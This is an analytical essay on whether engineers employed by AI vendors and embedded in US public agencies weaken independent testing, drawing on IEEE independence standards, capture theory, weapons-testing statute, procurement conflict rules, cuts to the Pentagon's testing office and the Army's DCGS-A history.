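# Do vendor engineers embedded in public agencies weaken independent evaluation of AI systems?

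## What embedded vendor engineers do and what makes an evaluation independent

An embedded vendor engineer is employed by the company that sells a system but works inside the organisation that buys it, alongside its staff and with access to its data. The software industry calls this role "forward deployed engineer". It began at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, governments and businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft now hire forward deployed engineers too, some of whom work in public agencies.

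Public agencies have to judge whether the AI systems they buy work. An evaluation is independent when the evaluators do not depend on the vendor, or on the office that wants the system, for their methods, management or funding. An embedded engineer can influence what the agency asks for, how it tests the product and whether it accepts the result, so the vendor may partly evaluate its own product. Evaluation can also be weak without embedded engineers if the agency has no technical skills of its own or its testers lack staff, tools or authority.

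### The job

OpenAI's government team recruits such engineers through a public job posting, *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*. OpenAI pays the engineer between $145,800 and $280,000 a year plus equity, so the engineer also has a small stake in the company's success. The team looks for candidates with an active top-secret clearance, and the job requires up to 50% travel, including work on site with defence, intelligence and other federal customers.

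According to the posting, the engineer scopes the work, sets its order, trades off scope against speed and quality, and writes code when that helps. The posting mentions no supervisor on the government side. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) quotes a Palantir listing that compares the role to that of a start-up's chief technology officer, in small teams "with minimal supervision". The job as written leaves much to the engineer's discretion, though government managers presumably have more say in practice than a recruitment advertisement suggests.

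The access is wide. The engineer builds whole applications, from infrastructure to the screen the official uses, and so can usually see the data that flows through them and change how they behave. Information also travels back: OpenAI wants "field signal" from its engineers to influence its own product plans. There is a commercial side as well. The government posting asks the engineer to build relationships with the customer's leadership and to guide customers towards getting more value from their applications. Many start-ups go further and use these engineers to win over undecided buyers, according to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*

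Embedded engineers don't always work for the company that sells the software. Deloitte, a consultancy, recruits under the title *Palantir Forward Deployed Engineer*, so a person who builds on Palantir's software inside a client may work for another firm that has its own reasons for wanting the project to continue.

Orosz reports that Palantir called its forward deployed engineers "Deltas" and had more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016. OpenAI set up its team only in 2025. Job postings for the role have since grown steeply from a low base. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), a careers guide, cites data from the job site Indeed showing 643 postings in April 2025 and 5,330 in April 2026. Fore cites figures from Lightcast, a labour-market data firm, showing that postings for January to August 2026 were more than 1,000% higher than for the same months of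 2025.

AI companies have also begun to assemble large teams of such engineers, partly by acquiring other firms. The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, launched with more than $4 billion and a deal to acquire a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A second acquisition brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Anthropic's joint venture Ode has about 160, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. These ventures aim mainly at businesses, and none of the figures counts engineers in government separately.

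### One tool, from idea to update

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI tool to read disability claims and flag those that lack medical evidence. The purchase has six steps, and at each one an embedded engineer could alter what an evaluator later sees.

Embedded engineers' work starts with helping to choose what the AI will be used for. OpenAI says a typical engagement by its deployment company starts with a diagnosis of where AI could create most value, after which the customer's leaders and operating teams help to pick a few workflows. An engineer who knows what the model does well will steer the agency towards flagging missing documents and away from, say, weighing two doctors' contradictory reports. That may be excellent advice, but it also means that the evaluator is given a task the product is likely to do well, and probably never hears of the uses that were dropped or of a cheaper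 remedy such as a better claim form.

The next step is to write the requirements, which state what the tool must do. In a second posting, OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare*, the engineer's work includes turning the customer's workflows into "technical requirements and measurable outcomes". That job is with hospitals and insurers, but the engineer in the government posting also maps the customer's problems and scopes the work. An engineer who knows that the tool reads handwriting badly may write a requirement that covers only typed claims, and a misread handwritten form then no longer counts as a failure. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, by a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, distinguishes verification, which shows that software matches its specification, from validation, which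 shows that it meets its operational goals. An evaluator who only verifies the tool cannot catch the omission of handwritten claims, because it is in the specification itself.

Then somebody has to choose the test data and the measures. Say the agency wants 95% of claims sorted correctly, and nine claims in ten are typed. The tool sorts 95% of typed claims correctly but only 60% of handwritten ones. It would fail with 91.5% on a test set with the true mixture, but pass with 95% on typed claims alone. An engineer with a deadline might leave out handwritten forms just because they take longer to scan and label, without meaning to cheat. The choice of measure can also mislead. If one claim in ten lacks evidence, a tool that never flags anything is right 90% of the time.

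A developmental test is used to find and fix faults while the system is being built, and the engineer clearly belongs there. OpenAI expects its healthcare engineers to use evaluation results to improve the system. But if the final test reuses the same claims, the score will overstate how the tool does on new ones, because the engineer has already tuned it to the old ones. In an operational test, ordinary users work with the system in realistic conditions. An engineer who sits beside the clerks and restarts a stuck job or rewords a query helps produce the result, and the agency may later have to use the tool without that help. United States procurement rules bar contractors from some tests of their own systems, but not from every role related to those tests.

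At acceptance, the agency formally decides that the tool is good enough to pay for or use. The measures of the engineer's success in the healthcare posting include adoption in production and evaluations that establish acceptance criteria and readiness for launch. The engineer therefore helps set the criteria and has a professional interest in the product meeting them. An agency official still signs, but probably on the basis of a summary, and whoever drafts it can list poor handwriting recognition as either a failed requirement or a known limitation due to be fixed.

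Updates come last and may matter most for AI. OpenAI promotes systems "designed to improve as new models, tools, and deployment patterns come online". That appeals to buyers, but it makes evaluation harder because the version an evaluator reports on may be gone within months. Vendor staff often stay on after launch. Palantir has advertised for data engineers to support the day-to-day operation of customers' installations of Foundry, its data platform. An engineer in that position can swap the model or rewrite its instructions, and may also have built the logs that would show a drop in quality. The test will be repeated only if someone on the agency's side knows that the tool has changed and has the standing to ask for a new test.

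### Three kinds of independence

In software engineering, the professional body IEEE publishes standard 1012 on verification and validation, and its 2005 edition defines independence by three parameters (IEEE, 2005). IEEE (2025) has since replaced that edition, but *SWE-141*, a page of NASA's software handbook, uses the same three parameters. *SWE-141* also rules out evaluators who are part of a company associated with the developer.

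Technical independence means that the evaluators took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. The benefits agency would lose it if its testers borrowed the vendor engineer's scoring program. If that program counted blank answers as correct, the testers' result would repeat the vendor's mistake, however honest they were. IEEE allows some shared tools where a separate version would cost too much, if the evaluators test the tools themselves first.

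Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the program's developers and managers does the evaluation. The evaluators choose what to test, how and when, and report their findings without needing anyone's approval. The Shuttle program had only partial managerial independence. An outside contractor, Intermetrics, checked the flight software, but it reported to NASA at the same level as the companies that wrote the software. The National Academies committee found that Intermetrics concentrated on ascent and descent and turned to other parts only after the program had identified them as a pressing issue.

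Financial independence means that the developers do not control the evaluation budget. The committee's stricter definition also bars the program's managers from controlling it. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center lacked full financial independence from the Shuttle program. It reported to the centre's director, outside the program's chain of command, but the program paid for some of the office's checks. If the program had run short of money, it could have cut those checks.

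IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much of each kind they preserve:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical: a separate organisation evaluates | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: evaluators report to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
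| Internal: the developer's own staff evaluate | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's staff check procedures from inside the team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The bottom row can mislead because the standard uses "embedded" for an evaluator who sits with the developers and belongs to their company, while a vendor engineer in a public agency is a developer who sits with the buyer. The daily contact may be similar, and it may carry the same danger the committee saw, "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". But the agency still pays its own testers and appoints their managers, so embedding most directly threatens technical independence. Financial and managerial independence can be lost for a reason that has little to do with the vendor: the testers may work for the program office, which runs the purchase and has to deliver it.

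### How an overseer comes to side with the overseen

Theories of capture try to explain why an overseer might serve the interests or adopt the outlook of those it oversees. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for the material version in 1971, when he wrote that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, and a later appraisal on ProMarket holds that his most famous line overclaims. Material capture usually works through money for the agency, pressure through friendly legislators and the hope of a better-paid job in the industry. The hope of a better-paid job applies most easily to embedded engineers. Fore puts the median advertised salary for the role above $188,000, and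 a civil servant who tests the product may well want such a job.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argues that self-interest does not fully explain why American bank regulators before 2008 came to believe that deregulation served the public. He says they were also swayed by influences unrelated to argument or gain. ProMarket summarises the three he identifies: regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. A vendor engineer could have all three kinds of influence, as a colleague who shares the agency's mission, has rare skills and works alongside its staff. The contact can also be long, since OpenAI's teams of one to five engineers stay with a customer for months or years, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese-language account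 of a Wall Street Journal report.

Cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) wrote, "I completely concede the identification problem," noting that regulatory decisions have many causes and that data on social ties are scarce. Similarly, a lenient test in an agency full of vendor engineers would be consistent with cultural capture, but a hurried program office could produce the same test without the engineers' influence.

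Capture can also work through dependence on information. Kwak cites two legal scholars, Wendy Wagner, who describes interest groups that swamp an agency with complex material, and Nicholas Bagley, who describes an agency that relies on the firms it oversees for information and cannot review it sceptically. This form of capture probably fits AI purchases best. It is also the hardest to separate from a lack of skill, since an agency that cannot interpret a vendor's test results depends on the vendor whether or not the vendor's engineers are embedded there.

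All these theories of capture concern regulators, who are meant to keep a distance from industry. A buyer has chosen the product and wants it to work. The program office may therefore favor the product without being captured, which makes the position of whoever tests for the agency more important.

### The case for embedding

The agency's lack of technical skill is also the best argument for having the engineers there. A Palantir executive whom Fore quotes describes the customers as "incredibly skilled but non-technical operators", which seems fair for many public offices. Somebody has to connect the model to old databases and odd local procedures. The person who built the system also knows where it tends to break, so an evaluator who can ask them will find some faults faster than one who works from the manual.

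There is some evidence for the gain in speed. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that independent checking caught errors everyone else would have missed, but that findings took longer to reach developers the further the checkers were from daily development. The committee considered the exchange between checkers and developers the most valuable part of such checking.

In a recent example from business, staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on a tool to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined them and proposed a new design. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, 赵 reports. BBVA is a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company, so it has a stake in how the work is seen. The new design included AI agents that review the output of other agents. That may well be good engineering, but it means the vendor's engineer supplied part of the checking. OpenAI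 also argues for working closely with customers in defence, where it presents its engineers as a safeguard in the Pentagon's classified systems.

Evaluators can, however, work closely with developers and still keep some independence. In IEEE's integrated arrangement, evaluators work alongside developers and give up some technical independence for quick feedback, while a separate organisation controls their management and funding. An agency could in principle do the same with embedded vendor engineers, but it would need its own testers with enough skill to disagree with them.

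### Three questions for any case

Whether an embedded engineer weakened a particular evaluation depends on whether vendor staff shaped what the agency tested, whether they took part in the testing, and whether the agency could still have stopped the system after a bad result.

Requirements, early drafts and the rules for selecting test data help explain what the agency tested, and they are often the hardest records to obtain. Test reports should show who ran the trials and who sat beside the users. The clearest sign of who can stop a system is whether the agency halts the purchase after an evaluator reports a serious fault.

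An agency's decision to go ahead with a system after a bad test is not in itself evidence against embedding, because testers with no authority would have been overruled even without vendor engineers present. The case against the engineers is stronger where the agency had capable testers with the power to object, and vendor staff narrowed the test or softened its findings before the testers could use that power.

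## United States rules that keep contractors from testing their own systems

Congress's strictest rule against contractors testing their own systems applies to weapons. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in the Pentagon. According to POGO, a Washington watchdog group, troops had previously received weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing. In 1989 Congress barred contractors' employees by statute from conducting the final tests of their own company's weapon. No such statute covers civilian agencies as a whole. They rely on general rules about contractors' conflicts of interest and, since April 2025, on two White House memoranda about AI.

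### The statute on weapons tests

The 1989 statute is now section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Under subsection (a), a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until it has completed an initial operational test. Under subsection (b), DOT&E's director must approve the test plan in writing, including its projected funding, and must report afterwards on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the report in the same form as the defence secretary, and the Pentagon can't make its final decision on full production until Congress has it. The director has no veto, so a secretary may still buy a weapon that failed its test, but Congress will already have the report. The Pentagon may also put a weapon into use before the final production decision, in which case the director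 reports as soon as practicable afterwards.

Subsection (d) bars anyone employed by the contractor for the system from being involved in conducting the operational test that subsection (a) requires. The ban does not apply to the extent that the defence secretary plans for those employees to help operate, maintain and support the system in combat. This exception is presumably meant to keep the test realistic. If the manufacturer's mechanics will service a helicopter in wartime, a test without them would give a misleading picture of how often it can fly.

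Under subsection (e), DOT&E may not hire anyone to advise on a system's test if they helped develop, produce or test that system for the military. The director can waive this rule in writing if there are enough safeguards for the adviser's impartiality, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver. The subsection also bars a contractor that took part in a system's development, production or testing from being involved "(in any way)" in setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation in the operational test. This second rule has no waiver and exempts only contractors whose sole part was testing for the federal government.

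Subsection (f) charges the required tests to the program's funds for the system under test, so the statute falls short of the financial independence that the National Academies committee wanted. The director's power over the test plan is a partial safeguard, because a program office that offers too little money cannot start its test, but it helps less with long-term investment. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Air Force and Navy officials said that testers depend on the programs for funding and have no money of their own to invest in digital tools.

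### An AI service whose engineers stay

Suppose the Army buys an AI service that searches drone video for vehicles. The vendor's engineers work at each headquarters, where they repair data links and adjust the model, and the Army plans to keep them there in wartime. Suppose also that the purchase counts as a major weapon program, so section 4171 applies in full.

The statute does not restrict the engineers before the operational test, so they can help write the requirements, run developmental tests and tune the model until the day before. Once the test begins they may not run or score it, but the exception for combat support lets them do the job they would do in war. If the system stalls in 12 of 100 missions and an engineer restarts it in time in ten of them, the test will show 98 successes, while a headquarters with no engineer would have had 88. The higher figure is fair if every headquarters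 will have an engineer on the same shifts and with the same access, but misleading if the vendor sends its five best people to the test and later shares one engineer among four headquarters.

The exception matters more for AI than for helicopters because so much of what AI vendors sell is service. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems told the auditors that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms. Excluding the vendor's engineers from a test would therefore misjudge many AI systems, but if they take part, the test partly measures their work. Testers could separate the two by recording every time the engineers intervene and reporting results with and without that help, though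 Section 4171 does not require this.

Even when the exception allows engineers to take part in the test, the ban on setting criteria still applies. An engineer could not set criteria for the Army's operational test in the way described in OpenAI's healthcare posting. In practice, the ban is easier to apply to documents than to software. If testers rely on logs the vendor built, the vendor has already decided which failures are recorded. The ban on conducting tests applies to employees of "the contractor for the system", which plainly covers the lead company but may not cover the supplier of a language model inside that company's product.

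Subsection (d), however, will not apply to most AI purchases, because it covers only major programs that involve a weapon system. A chatbot for staff officers is not a weapon, and lawyers could dispute whether software that finds targets but does not fire at them counts as one. Subsection (b) uses a broader definition from another section of the code, which lets the director designate additional programs as major. DOT&E can therefore take charge of the test plan for a program that the ban on the contractor's employees does not cover. The rule on criteria refers simply to "a system" and may apply more widely than the ban, though only to operational tests.

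The Pentagon's faster purchasing routes leave a larger gap. The middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, currently falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Pentagon's instruction on its software pathway also keeps programs there out of the "major" category, even when their cost exceeds the usual threshold. Section 4171 makes the test a condition for leaving low-rate production, which fits poorly with software because it has no production line. An embedded engineer can replace the model a month after a successful test, and the section does not require a new test.

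### Conflicts of interest in other purchases

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases, addresses the problem through its rules on organisational conflicts of interest. These conflicts arise when a contractor's other work could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Lawyers sort them into three types: unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. An engineer embedded in the benefits agency that wants an AI tool for disability claims could cause any of them.

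Unequal access to information arises if the engineer sees a rival's prices or the agency's unpublished plans, and the vendor then bids for the next contract with knowledge other bidders lack. This harms competition more directly than it harms testing, but it can weaken evaluation over time because an agency with only one serious bidder has nothing to compare the product with.

Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the requirements for a contract that it then tries to win. The requirement that covers only typed claims would be an example. In its long-standing form, the regulation bars a contractor that prepares the work statement for a competitive purchase from supplying the system. But it exempts a contractor that is the only possible source, took part in the development and design work, or was one of several that helped with the statement. The regulation treats a developer's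 head start as unavoidable and therefore not unfair. Many vendors with embedded engineers could probably claim an exemption, often because those engineers have been developing the system inside the agency.

Impaired objectivity is the most relevant to independent evaluation. It arises when a contractor has to judge its own work, for example if the agency pays the vendor to advise whether the claims tool is good enough. The regulation has long required safeguards before a contractor evaluates its own products or services for the government.

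Officials enforce all three rules mainly when they award a contract. The contracting officer has to look for conflicts beforehand and then avoid, neutralise or mitigate them, and a losing bidder can protest. These checks work poorly against an engineer who removes the difficult cases from a test set two years into a contract, because there is no losing bidder to protest and few outsiders would know. The agency's head can waive a rule in writing if applying it would not be in the government's interest. Congress has set separate limits on lead systems integrators, companies that manage whole programs for the Pentagon, but those limits do not cover an ordinary embedded engineer.

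These rules are being rewritten under an April 2025 order from President Trump to keep in the FAR only provisions that are required by statute or otherwise necessary for simplicity, effectiveness, or economic and national security. GAO reported that by April 2026 the council in charge of the regulation had issued new text part by part, and agencies were expected to adopt it through their own guidance, with formal rulemaking to follow. The three types of conflict should survive because the 2022 Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act names them and requires the council to define them and give examples. The exemptions and procedures depend more on the regulation itself. Until the rulemaking ends, an agency's own guidance may matter as much as the permanent text.

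Some of the largest AI purchases fall outside the FAR. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies under a separate authority for "other transactions". The FAR generally doesn't apply to such agreements, so any limits on conflicts of interest have to come from other law or from terms the Pentagon negotiates. These agreements appeal to companies that dislike the government's usual rules on accounting and intellectual property, but GAO has found that they also risk reducing accountability and transparency.

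Sometimes an agency has set no ground rules for a contractor to bias. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, acquired software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot for which the agency had stated no requirement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had a requirement but could not enforce it. To meet a deadline for an AI tool that helps communities plan for hazards, it used an existing contract that did not let it require further vendor testing after the award. GAO mentions no embedded engineers in either case. Lacking a requirement, or the right to require tests, was enough to limit the evaluation.

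### What the White House requires of agencies that use AI

In April 2025, after President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memoranda M-25-21, on the use of AI, and M-25-22, on its purchase. Neither applies to AI in national security systems, so they exclude much of the military and intelligence work for which vendors recruit engineers with security clearances.

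M-25-21's main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The disability tool would probably qualify if clerks acted on its flags. The agency must test such a system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review from within the agency, and monitor the system once it is in use.

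This is the closest thing to DOT&E in the civilian rules, but it is much weaker. The reviewer belongs to the agency that wants the tool and has no separate channel for reporting to Congress. Unlike subsection (d), the memorandum does not ban the vendor's employees from taking part in the test. If the agency has no access to the model or its data, it may query the service and observe the answers, which its own staff can do. It may also give evaluation data to the vendor and receive the results, in which case the vendor runs the test.

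An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these duties for a particular system. The officer has to find in writing that the duty would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and has to report the waiver to OMB. This creates a record, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to interpret "unacceptable obstacle" broadly.

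M-25-22 is firmer on contract terms than on testing. According to GAO's summary, agencies should include terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor, but they "are encouraged" to test a proposed system before the award and throughout its life. They should also oversee the system after purchase and bring together staff from different fields to plan it.

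Agencies may not have enough technical staff. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said limited access to data scientists, software engineers and similar experts made it harder to buy AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the team behind an automated system for benefits decisions struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor. An agency short of such experts will find a vendor's engineer very useful but will have trouble recognising when the engineer's advice favours the vendor.

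### Fewer testers, fewer programs, fewer public reports

DOT&E is the most independent of the bodies that apply these rules, and it has shrunk sharply. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The office had filled 106 of its 126 authorised civilian positions, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the order removed about 76 occupied civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office was back to 45 positions by January 2026.

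The recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment program, the unit closest to software, went from ten positions to five and back to nine, while the land warfare area fell from 19 to four and had recovered only to five. Military Times reports that the office also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. Yet DOT&E's April 2023 plan had called for new guidance on testing AI-enabled systems.

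The testing office lost seniority and access to data as well as staff. Hegseth's memo allowed it no more than one senior executive, and it lost its deputy directors at that rank, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general in arguments with the military services. Mid-level staff took on the deputies' duties alongside their own. The memo also ended contractor support within seven days. That cut the staff off for about two months from central test data, which the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses manages for the Pentagon. Independent testing therefore depended on a contractor, though one that did not sell the weapons.

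DOT&E's oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. POGO gives lower figures, a drop from 251 to 152 after the staff cuts. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because DOT&E decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. It is uncertain how much the staff shortage influenced those decisions.

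Only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts were on the list in February 2026, although Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. They also said that they now had more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The warning came from staff whose office had lost people, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a shortfall.

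Embedded engineers did not cause any of this. If a test after May 2025 misses a serious fault, the shortage of testers alone may explain it. The shortage and vendor influence can also make each other worse. An action officer with too many programs and no background in electronic warfare will probably depend more on what the program office and the vendor supply, and will have less time to notice what they left out.

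Outsiders have also lost easy access to the results. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, which include its findings on the Army's intelligence software. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the office had pulled all its public reports. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses, and has published its own copies. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security, which is hard to reconcile with the files being left online and the reports being unclassified. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal laws that require an unclassified annual report and public access to it.

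Congress has objected to the cuts, so far with little effect. Its defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its duties. In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter in which Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. The Pentagon also missed a 60-day deadline to report to Congress on how the cuts affected testing, and had still not submitted the report as of May 2026.

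### The case for speed, and for testing earlier

The Pentagon defends the cuts by arguing that DOT&E had grown beyond its legal role. In his memo, Hegseth cites an internal review that found that redundant work and work not required by law slowed the delivery of weapons, and he promises savings of more than $300 million a year. The point about duplication has some merit, because the Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own organisation for operational tests, and DOT&E mostly oversees their work. But those organisations belong to the departments that buy the weapons, so they can't fully replace an office that reports to the secretary and Congress. In their letter, Warren and her colleagues asked for the analysis behind the savings.

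Speed is the stronger argument. GAO reported in 2025 that the Pentagon expected 79 major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with ten years for a similar group in 2019. A 12-year cycle is too slow for AI models that companies replace within months. In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of defence buying and said he meant to accept more risk in purchasing to reduce risk in operations. Delaying new equipment for one more test can also lead to deaths if soldiers are fighting with obsolete equipment.

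GAO agrees that the Pentagon tests too late, but it wants testers to have a larger role. It argues that programs often start with unrealistic assumptions, and that tests are then blamed for delays when they reveal the faults. It proposes involving testers when a program first plans its purchase, testing in short cycles, and collecting users' opinions throughout. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that developers used to learn what a test had found only after the report was signed, and that contractors and testers needed to collaborate more.

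The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. According to Warren's letter, it had addressed none of them by August 2026.

GAO's proposal resembles IEEE's integrated arrangement. It is a reasonable answer to the complaint that independence makes testing slow, and it does not support letting the vendor take over the evaluation. But GAO also wants testers to use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a weapon, and the company that designs the weapon would develop them. If a twin contains the company's mistaken assumptions, the government's test will repeat them. Section 4171 offers partial protection because an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count as the required operational test. Testers would still need the skill to check the twin against reality, and officials at several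 services told GAO that they already struggled to compete with private pay for people who have it.

### The Pentagon's AI oversight office

Much of the Pentagon's AI never reaches DOT&E, which makes the department's internal AI oversight more important. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has principal responsibility both for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing its responsible use. The office's Responsible AI Division has the same dual role. CDAO officials said the division was to accelerate adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and also to reduce policy barriers. Combining these roles may be sensible management, but a unit that has to speed up adoption lacks the independence of DOT&E.

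The division also lacks staff, with only three of its ten authorised positions filled as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. CDAO told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its current restructuring. GAO found that the council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the same audit, reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing needs.

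In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO from direct supervision by the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts thought the move could reduce the focus on AI and add bureaucratic barriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, disagreed in an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the move had let the office work much more quickly. Both sides were mainly concerned with how fast the Pentagon could deliver AI, rather than whether anyone independent would test it.

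GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements for the system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The sample is too small to represent the whole department, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. The Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A tester who cannot see inside a model can still measure what it does, but may have to ask the vendor's engineer why it failed.

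## The US Army's intelligence and command software, 2011 to 2026

From 2012 to 2023 DOT&E reported repeatedly on the Army's main intelligence software, the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A). Analysts use it to gather informants' reports, intercepted messages and drone video and combine them into one account of what the enemy is doing, a task the Army calls fusion. Northrop Grumman was the main contractor for the version the Army tested in 2011 and 2012. Palantir first competed with the system and later supplied part of it. The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), the Army's own testing organisation, ran most of the tests, while DOT&E approved or rejected the test plans and judged the results.

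### The laboratory with one door

In August and September 2011 ATEC tested DCGS-A in a laboratory at Fort Huachuca, Arizona. DOT&E reported that operators could carry out all key missions, although the software could fuse reports on only four of the six kinds of subject it had to cover. Analysts had to fuse reports on the other two, individuals and organisations, by hand. The software lost an essential function every 3.8 hours on average, against a requirement of 160 hours. Even so, in January 2012 DOT&E judged the system mature enough to enter production in preparation for its operational test.

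That test took place in May and June 2012 at Fort Stewart, Georgia, where a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division ran the system in a realistic field layout. This time DOT&E found it not operationally effective, not operationally suitable and not survivable. The system hindered the analysts' work, interrupted them with a reboot or failure about every eight hours, and was inadequately protected against cyberattack.

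DOT&E traced the first of these verdicts to the layout. DCGS-A had a section for Secret information and a more restricted one for top-secret intelligence. A single secured door connected them in the laboratory, but razor wire and guarded entrances separated them in the field. The fusion software ran only in the top-secret section, although most of the data it needed were Secret. Analysts therefore had to go back and forth past the guards and send data through an electronic checkpoint between the two networks. People who managed informants had their tools split between the two sections. The software was divided the same way in the laboratory, but crossing between sections there presumably took so little time that nobody saw a problem.

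Independence did not prevent this mistake, because DOT&E had approved the plan for the laboratory test. It says the mistake happened because poor training and unfinished procedures took up the testers' attention in 2011 and kept them from following a mission from beginning to end. The test also left out cyberattacks. DOT&E does not say that the contractor's staff helped choose the laboratory layout.

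The Army responded by removing the top-secret section and correcting the worst security faults. In November 2012 DOT&E wrote that this reduced version, Release 1, would be at least as good as what soldiers already had, and the Pentagon approved full deployment in December. Release 1 did not fully meet the requirement for fusion because the fusion software had been removed with the top-secret section, but analysts could still do the task with more manual work. After the failed test, the Army's requirements council also abolished the 160-hour reliability requirement. The Army, as the buyer, thus made a change that a vendor's engineer who wanted the system to pass would have welcomed.

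### The survey that the Army recalled

While ATEC was preparing the field test, officers in Afghanistan were asking for Palantir's software instead. They said it helped them find buried bombs, and the 82nd Airborne Division wanted to buy it. In February 2012 the Army's chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, ordered ATEC to assess the software. ATEC interviewed soldiers and finished a 50-page report on 25 April. According to The Washington Times (2012), which obtained internal Army documents, ATEC praised Palantir in the report, recommended installing more of its software in Afghanistan and criticised DCGS-A as too slow.

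ATEC then withdrew the report and issued a new version dated 25 May. The new version omitted the recommendation for more Palantir equipment, a proposal for formal training courses, and a paragraph on how the software let soldiers search several databases at once. It also moved a supervisor's complaint that DCGS-A was "overcomplicated" from the recommendations to a collection of comments in the last pages. A senior enlisted man in Afghanistan told recipients to destroy every copy of the April version and asked for the names of people who had received it.

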